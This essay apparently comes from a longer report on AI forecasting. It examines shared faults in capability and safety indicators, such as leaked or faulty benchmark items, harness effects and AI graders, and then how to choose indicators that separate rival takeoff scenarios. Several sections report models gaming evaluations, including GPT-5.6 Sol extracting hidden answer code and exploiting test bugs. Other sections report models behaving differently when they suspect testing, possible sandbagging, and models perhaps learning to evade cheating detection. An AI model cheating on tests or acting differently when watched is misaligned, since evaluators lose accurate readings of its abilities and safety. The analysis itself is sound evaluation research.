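Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. The problem is worse for observers of AI, because telling a joint miss rate of 6.3% from one of 0.8% would take dozens of target events, and so far there have been none. Observers therefore can't estimate β from past events and have to look for the shared causes directly.

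### Faulty questions and cheating

On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, automatic tests decide whether a model's repair works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that an OpenAI audit in early 2026 found leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tests rejected every solution written without information about what they expect, a score much above 84% would suggest that the model had such information.

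FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, needed even broader repairs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly loses the same points, so comparing models won't reveal the error. The error also affects every index, forecast and news story that uses the score.

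Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

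| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours, the estimate under the usual rule of counting cheating as failure, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, so the choice of rule determines whether the model looks like no advance or an enormous one. The suite has over 100 tasks, but adding more wouldn't have helped, because the same rule applies to all of them. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The usual rule's estimate may be too low, since a model that cheats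 on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and the estimate that counts cheating as success is probably much too high.

Rates of cheating also differ a lot between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A benchmark that failed to catch such exploits would inflate some developers' scores far more than others.

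### The software around the model

ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day, each with a different harness. A *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

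The standard score, from a neutral harness, is better for comparing models, but the higher score is a better guide to what a well-equipped user could do, which is usually what matters for early warning. If every benchmark in a portfolio used a neutral harness, all the scores could be too low by a similar margin, and nothing in them would show it.

*Elicitation* is the wider effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time or extra training. Weak elicitation also lowers many capability readings together. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournaments for AI forecasting programs, the five best programs with good supporting software beat their own plain versions by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the review estimates that good software is equivalent to around nine months of progress. If that held for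 other skills, warnings from a portfolio of poorly elicited tests would come most of a year late. It may not hold, since forecasting depends heavily on searching for information.

Evaluators can handicap a competitor's model without meaning to. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, most of the tests used text-based supporting software that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

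### Models that recognise a test

*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. In 2025, researchers from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All the models guessed "test" too often.

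Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have since gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Test awareness can also affect indicators on unrelated subjects. OpenAI found that as it trained its models for capability, they reasoned more about grading and oversight in safety tests, capability tests and games.

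People usually worry that this will make dangerous models look safe. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this could happen. A model may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capability, or it may appear more cooperative on safety tests than it is. The best recent measurement found a distortion in the other direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar decisions in real use. The test checked whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated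 in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. This makes sense, because a model watching for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a planted warning.

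Hsu and Arnesen then changed the suspected cause directly. Telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models from one developer are a small sample, but the experiment is much stronger evidence than a count of how often models mention tests.

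peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a large effect from a single added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it made almost no difference (57% to 53%). This might seem to contradict Hsu and Arnesen, but the line also gives a hint about the objective, so the two results may fit together. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

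If the result holds up, low cheating rates in tests are harder to interpret. Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra may mean that the model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it suspects it is being tested. Similarly, METR took some comfort in how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was to detect, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to evade detection.

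How often models mention tests is an imperfect measure of how often they recognise them. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean less awareness, or awareness that the model doesn't put into words. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage of OpenAI's system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

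No fixed correction will make the readings accurate, because the gap between behavior in tests and in use differs between models, and its direction depends on what each model predicts evaluators want. More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI built tests from real incidents and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. But OpenAI warns, in the post that Infobae covers, that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

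### AI systems as graders and forecasters

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models. Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models, for example, relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the output, which may have biased the results. An AI grader repeats the same kind of mistake, so its errors don't average out over thousands of answers. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and any wrong answer that sounds confident. If a model gets 50% of answers right and 10% of its wrong answers sound confident, it scores 55% on every benchmark that this grader marks. If the model learns to sound more confident, its scores rise on all of those benchmarks, even if its answers are no more accurate.

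Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The same is true of extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that people have started making many versions again, now that language models can write them with little effort. Ten versions from one language model probably share more faults than the versions written by Knight and Leveson's students, who had different teachers. An experiment like theirs could measure how many more, with models from several developers in place of the students.

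Human checks are worth the effort, but the checkers have to look at the work itself. In peralice's tests, AI graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the transcripts, peralice thought the graders had bugs, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code, and that the graders had been right.

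Forecasting is a harder case because the outcomes may never be known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts by leading AI models of catastrophic risks, including those caused by AI. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

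The institute offers this as a supplement to human forecasts. Its main evidence is that the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on its own test, ForecastBench. As Epoch AI explains, ForecastBench asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so leaked answers, one possible shared cause of error, can't inflate the scores. But its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of, for example, economic and financial statistics, and their answers eventually become known. Forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked this way, so if every model in the group had the same blind spot about unprecedented events, ForecastBench probably wouldn't reveal it.

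The models also learned from overlapping text, all work through an agentic harness, and search the same web, where they can read about the benchmark scores used in other indicators. Suppose each of five forecasts is typically wrong by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the five is typically wrong by 4.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the average is typically wrong by 8.2 points, and using twenty models only reduces that to 7.9.

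Changes on the dashboard are probably more informative than levels, because a constant shared bias affects last week's forecast and this week's equally. The comparison works only while the group of models stays the same, since replacing an old model with a new one can move the forecast even if nothing in the world has changed. A portfolio should therefore treat AIRO as one indicator, however many models contribute to it. Like the panel of forecasters in the first section, it adds little to a benchmark result that is already in the models' source material.

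### Figures that only the developer can supply

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison needed records of real use, and only OpenAI has those records for its models. The best remedy for test awareness therefore makes outsiders more dependent on the developer. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI for figures on its agents' success with research tasks, and on Anthropic for much of the evidence on how AI is speeding up work there.

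An outside evaluator reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, using access that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

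METR found no usable time horizon but still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but because it depends partly on OpenAI's data too, someone who already follows OpenAI's published scores shouldn't count it as separate confirmation of them. Relying on the long-term trend also gives little warning if capabilities depart from it.

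Dashboards can hide this dependence. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2026) lists among its capability sources Anthropic's own index of research automation and METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. The two have different authors and methods, but both depend at least partly on information from inside Anthropic.

### A provenance table

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backup parts fail differently. The equivalent for a portfolio is a *provenance table*, with a row for each indicator and columns for its data source, tasks, grader, harness, human baseline (the human performance it uses for comparison) and funder. Whoever fills it in marks every entry that appears more than once.

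In this invented portfolio, entries in italics recur:

| Indicator | Data source | Tasks | Grader | Harness | Human baseline | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time horizon | *Evaluator E* | *Task set S* | *Automatic tests* | *Agent H* | Paid engineers | *Foundation F* |
| 2. Coding benchmark | *Evaluator E* | *Task set S* | *Automatic tests* | *Agent H* | None | *Foundation F* |
| 3. Cyberattack test | *Developer D* | Private tasks | *Model M* | *D's agent* | None | *Developer D* |
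| 4. Research-task index | *Developer D* | Staff requests | *Model M* | *D's agent* | Staff estimates | *Developer D* |
| 5. Safety test | Evaluator G | Simulated office work | *Model M* | *Agent H* | None | Government |
| 6. AI forecasts | Web pages, including reports of 1 to 4 | Forecasting questions | None yet | Web-search agent | Expert forecasters | *Foundation F* |

The next step is to count how many indicators each repeated entry can affect, directly or indirectly. Model M grades indicators 3, 4 and 5, and the AI forecasters read reports of 3 and 4, so a fault in model M could distort four of the six indicators. A fault in agent H could also distort four (1, 2, 5 and 6). A repeated funder is usually less serious than a repeated grader because it doesn't grade answers, but it may influence which results appear.

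The table also shows when agreement between indicators is useful evidence. The time horizon and the coding benchmark differ only in their human baseline, so if both rise, the second rise adds little. The time horizon and the research-task index have no entries in common, so a rise in both is much stronger evidence. If an entry is unknown, it is safest to treat it as shared until someone finds out.

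None of these columns covers faults inside the tested model, and all six indicators might concern the same model. A seventh column could record whether the model can tell that it is being tested. This column would distinguish indicators based on real activity, such as incident reports and records of ordinary use, which test awareness is least likely to affect.

For each recurring entry, the observer should then write down which way a fault would push the readings, and a check that changes only that entry:

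| Shared cause | Effect on readings | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Raises capability scores | Use fresh questions of the same difficulty |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Lowers capability scores | Have experts review a sample of failures |
| Cheating | Raises scores if it counts as success, and may lower them if it counts as failure | Publish the result under both rules |
| Neutral harness or weak elicitation | Lowers capability scores | Rerun some tasks with the best available set-up |
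| Test awareness | Lowers capability scores if the model sandbags; moves safety scores either way | Compare with real use, or state the objective |
| AI grader | Either way, but in the same way wherever that grader marks | Have people regrade a sample |
| Developer's own figures | Either way, depending on what the developer gains | Give an outside evaluator the raw records |

Shared causes that lower capability readings make it less reassuring when no indicator fires, as in the beta-factor example, while those that raise readings make alarms less convincing. Suppose three indicators have the earlier hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10%, and that 30% of each indicator's false alarms come from leaked questions that affect all three. When the target event is absent, all three then give a false alarm together about 3% of the time, instead of the 0.1% expected if they were independent.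 If all three fire, the probability of the target event rises from 10% to about 65%, whereas three independent alarms would have raised it to 98%.

Faults that bias scores in opposite directions can also cancel out. On SWE-bench Verified, leaked problems raised scores while faulty tests lowered them, so a score could have been about right by accident. Repairing only one fault could then make the score less accurate. Like a replacement benchmark, a repaired one needs an overlap period with the old version.

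## Choosing indicators that tell rival scenarios apart

An indicator helps tell two scenarios apart only if its reading is more probable in one than in the other. Even an accurate indicator that shares no faults with the others may not meet this condition. Much of the argument about AI in late 2026 is between people who look at the same charts and expect very different things, so a portfolio needs some indicators that distinguish their scenarios.

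### Expected information

Suppose an observer considers a fast scenario and a slow scenario equally likely, and can watch for one of two developments over the next year. One is new records on coding tests, which have a probability of 0.9 in the fast scenario and 0.8 in the slow one. The other is a leading AI company letting AI agents choose its research directions, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03. (All four figures are made up.)

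New records will probably come, but they would raise the probability of the fast scenario only from 50% to 53%. A year without them, which has only a 15% chance of happening, would lower it to 33%. Agents choosing research directions would raise the probability from 50% to 91%, and a year in which they didn't would lower it to 42%.

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*, which puts the two developments on one scale. If one of two possible answers has probability *p*, the uncertainty is

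H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The *expected information* from an observation is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards, where each possible result counts in proportion to its probability:

- New records: 1 − (0.85 × 0.9975 + 0.15 × 0.918) = 0.014 bits
- Agents choosing directions: 1 − (0.165 × 0.440 + 0.835 × 0.981) = 0.108 bits

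Watching the agents is worth more than seven times as much, although the observer will probably see nothing.

| Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Chance of seeing it | Fast scenario if seen | Fast scenario if not seen | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 85% | 53% | 33% | 0.014 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 16.5% | 91% | 42% | 0.108 bits |
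| 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.65% | 91% | 49% | 0.009 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |

A high likelihood ratio is therefore not enough to make an indicator informative. An event with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.003 also has a ratio of ten, but it is so rare in both scenarios that an observer would expect to learn less from watching for it than from watching for coding records. Bits measure only how much an observer learns, not how useful that is for a decision.

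### The analysts' matrix

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for finding such observations called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks in each cell whether the evidence fits the hypothesis, and discards evidence that fits every hypothesis. Heuer's example is a high temperature, from which a doctor can learn that a patient is ill but little about which illness it is. The analyst then tries to disprove hypotheses and keeps the one with the least evidence against it.

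The *indicators validator*, which Heuer and Randolph Pherson describe in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, does the same for events that have not happened yet. Analysts list the scenarios and candidate indicators, rate how likely each indicator is in each scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely, and remove the indicators whose ratings are similar across all scenarios.

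Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour their first guess, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In the same study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to one, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

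These results suggest still using the matrix to choose indicators, but calculating the final probabilities. Numbers are also safer than words in the cells. In the example above, agents choosing research directions is "unlikely" in one scenario and "highly unlikely" in the other, so an analyst working with words might remove the more valuable row. The validator has been tested much less.

### What the rival camps predict

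A matrix for the AI dispute needs scenarios that their supporters would recognise. The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story with numerical estimates. In it, AI automates all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain, within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

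Their story gives values for 2026 that can be checked. By the end of the year, AI makes a leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast, and that company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. A central version of their model also put the 80% time horizon for coding at about three working weeks. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

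Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's rival position, "AI as normal technology", is that AI will have large effects, but spread over decades, because firms and institutions adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads, Narayanan makes the sharper prediction that even 100% automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs will cause no sudden break. He expects people to hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear.

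Others expect the capabilities themselves to level off. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to AI 2027, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, gives the fullest account of a slow path, the slowest he can argue for without a catastrophe or a deliberate pause. In his scenario, larger models bring smaller gains, reasoning models keep improving on neatly defined problems but not on messy ones, and agents disappoint year after year. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world is still recognisable.

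The last two camps both expect slow change, but they disagree about capability. If AI did every specifiable research task at a leading company by 2028, that would count against the plateau view but be quite compatible with Narayanan's.

### Newman's indicators

Newman wrote his slow scenario alongside a fast one so that he could look for differences between them. In the fast one, machine-generated training data works well, so computing power can replace both scarce text and scarce researchers, and AI speeds up its own development. Even in that scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. His definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

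The comparison gave him a list of developments that the public should see if AI is on the fast path:

- reasoning models keep improving, and the gains are reliable and broad
- the training methods also work on tasks without clear right answers
- AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat session, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's internal files
- systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick
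- many people use agents that plan over several hours in open environments such as the internet
- users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the cost worthwhile
- adoption spreads beyond the enthusiasts who rearrange their work around AI
- at least one larger model brings a broad advance, as GPT-4 did
- spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically
- about one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models

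On a fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI is not close.

The list is useful because Newman derived it from two written scenarios, but some items are much more useful than others. His slow scenario includes ever more impressive benchmark results, so better scores on neat problems hardly distinguish it from the fast one. The items about messy tasks distinguish them much better. Adoption may lag because of regulation, inertia or entrenched interests without slowing AI development itself, so a disappointing adoption figure is weaker evidence for the slow scenario than it seems.

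Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but left it off the list because he doubted outsiders could see it. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since provided a partial view. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Filling in the cells

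The table below applies the method to the three camps, using developments that might occur by the end of 2027. The probabilities are illustrative, not the camps' own estimates. The last two columns give the expected information for an observer who starts at even odds between the two camps named.

| Development by the end of 2027 | Fast takeoff | Normal technology | Plateau | Fast against normal | Normal against plateau |
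|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best benchmark scores keep rising | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 bits | 0.021 bits |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing geometrically | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.047 bits | 0.067 bits |
| AI writes and reviews most code changes at a leading company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.091 bits | 0.067 bits |
| Progress at a leading company runs at three times its old rate for a year, without faster growth in compute | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.205 bits | 0.011 bits |
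| AI agents choose a leading company's research directions | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.108 bits | 0.004 bits |

An observer can drop rising benchmark scores. Tripled progress is the best row for recognising a fast takeoff, but it barely helps to decide between normal technology and a plateau, because neither camp expects it. The spending and code-review rows separate those two better. Ranking the rows by a single total could leave an observer with several indicators for one dispute and none for another.

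The code-review row comes from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she prefers it to the share of code that AI writes, a figure company leaders like to quote. If people still check every change, AI may write nearly all the code without taking over much responsibility. She also wants to know how much high-level decision-making companies give to AI.

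Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect enormous change listen to people in the industry. A shared matrix of scenarios and indicators makes each side write down what it expects the other side's preferred evidence to show.

METR's time horizon is a well-known indicator, but it does a poor job of telling the rival scenarios apart. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about its recent growth, considers a doubling every three and a half months and lists three explanations: models could saturate the tests without reaching AGI, the pace could be temporary, or AGI could be on track for the late 2020s. Another year at the same pace would count against the second explanation, but the first and third would both remain possible.

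Forecasters who rely on time horizons have met the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict when AI would take over coding. They concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend will bend upwards, which leads to very different dates. The forecasters therefore added two other measures, company revenue and *uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to people's work.

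Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is distant, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. No score will change that person's mind, so a useful indicator would test whether higher scores go with better performance on real work.

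### Why evidence on automated research may not settle it

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop, partly to find indicators that would distinguish the possible paths of automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four models that participants had in mind.

| Model | AI's share of the research | Pace of progress | People's role |
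|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards all of it | Keeps accelerating | Shrinks towards zero |
| Fizzle | Rises | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stops at tasks AI can't do | Manageable | Remains close |
| Expanding pie | Rises, but new human tasks keep appearing | Possibly very fast | Remains central |

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, implies that if AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole would go only 1/0.2 = 5 times as fast.

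AI's share of the research rises in all four models, so it is a poor way to tell them apart until one of the curves stops rising. The pace of progress for a given amount of compute should separate explosion from fizzle, but only once the gains have begun to compound or fade. Toner and colleagues suggest a good test for an expanding pie, which is whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. They also suggest comparing how much compute companies give to experiments designed by AI with how much they give to those designed by people, since this shows how far leaders trust the AI's judgement.

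The workshop's main finding was that the dispute will be hard to settle in advance with evidence, because each side can explain away a contrary result. If models remain bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress will blame clumsy software and predict that models will catch up quickly once it improves. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress will expect the process to accelerate, while those who expect slow progress will say that these are the easy tasks, so automating them quickly only means that progress will stall sooner.

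Each explanation is reasonable, and one of them may be true. But someone who can explain either result after seeing it has not said which was more probable beforehand, so the cell stays blank. Toner and colleagues still rightly favour collecting the data, because even an ambiguous record limits how many explanations fit it.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks numbers from the group's own AI 2027 scenario and estimates that these quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025.

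| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, as of October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | Two trajectories | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error. Progress was slower than the published curve but slightly faster than a central curve from the same model. The overall figure is 65% when averaged over categories, but the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute.

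Uplift, meaning how much AI helps programmers, looks worst because the forecasters lowered their estimate for the start of 2025, which left their estimate for the end of the year roughly where the scenario had begun. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explains that the poor grade mostly reflects this revision to the level of uplift, not a change in their view of how fast it grows.

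The SWE-bench shortfall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark's faulty tests may have capped honest scores at about 84%, just below the prediction. The qualitative predictions did well, but some were easy. The forecasters note that one passage about how developers train models was already true when they published it.

The grades measure distance from only one scenario, AI 2027. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace favours that scenario over its rivals only if the rivals made that pace less likely, which the exercise doesn't assess. The pace fits a slower version of AI 2027, in which the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once the forecasters allow for slower growth in compute and staff. It also fits a scenario in which progress later levels off.

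In November 2026, the evidence moved the other way. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of their 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a figure under a 4% chance.

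An observation that improbable can shift opinion a long way, but how far depends on how often such a report would be wrong. Suppose the real acceleration has a probability of 4% on a fast view and 0.4% on a slow view, a likelihood ratio of ten. Suppose too that an assessment would always find a real acceleration, and would mistakenly report one 5% of the time when there was none. The report then has a probability of 8.8% on the fast view and 5.4% on the slow one. The ratio falls to 1.6, and an observer who started at even odds should move to 62% on the fast view instead of 91%. People should therefore check the measurement as well as revise their dates, particularly because METR itself cautions that the benchmark index may overstate real improvement.

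People who had expected an acceleration learned less from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor changes to earlier expectations, but noted that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How far the best questions narrowed disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, measured how much a well-chosen indicator can change people's forecasts. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave this a 20% chance. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave it 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved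 by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most.

Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

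That is a small gain, partly because the sceptic's starting probability is so low. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten moves only to 1.2%, which also closes about one point of the gap. The sceptic would need several independent pieces of evidence of that strength to approach 20%. Such questions may still be worth asking, since a tenfold change in a person's estimate of catastrophe could matter a great deal to what they support. The result also shows that existing portfolios fit the dispute badly, because self-replication is one of the capabilities that the audited public benchmarks didn't cover at all.

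Seeing who forecasts better in the short run may not settle long-run questions either. Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, cites a study the institute published in September 2025. Based on the few questions with known answers, the study found no statistically significant link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term existential risk.

### Where the method breaks

Some scenarios differ only in their later stages. For example, one quantity might double every period without limit, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000 (a logistic curve).

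| Doubling periods | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |

An indicator with an error of 20% can't separate the curves until about the eighth period. Real errors are often much larger. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran from 5 to 40 hours under its usual rule. No choice of threshold will fix this, so the observer needs to measure a different quantity that diverges sooner, such as the cause of the growth.

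Toner and colleagues face this problem with their ladder of research skills, which runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Full automation requires strategy, but data about that skill may not appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs instead. This is the best available substitute, but it assumes that strategy is not a different kind of obstacle from the lower skills, and the camps disagree about that assumption.

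More data may not bring certainty quickly. In early 2026, AI Futures Project doubted that the year's evidence would show with high confidence whether a takeoff would start in 2027. In a reply to a reader, it said that another year of evidence should reduce uncertainty on average, but could increase it if progress looks slow, because the possible dates would spread over more years.

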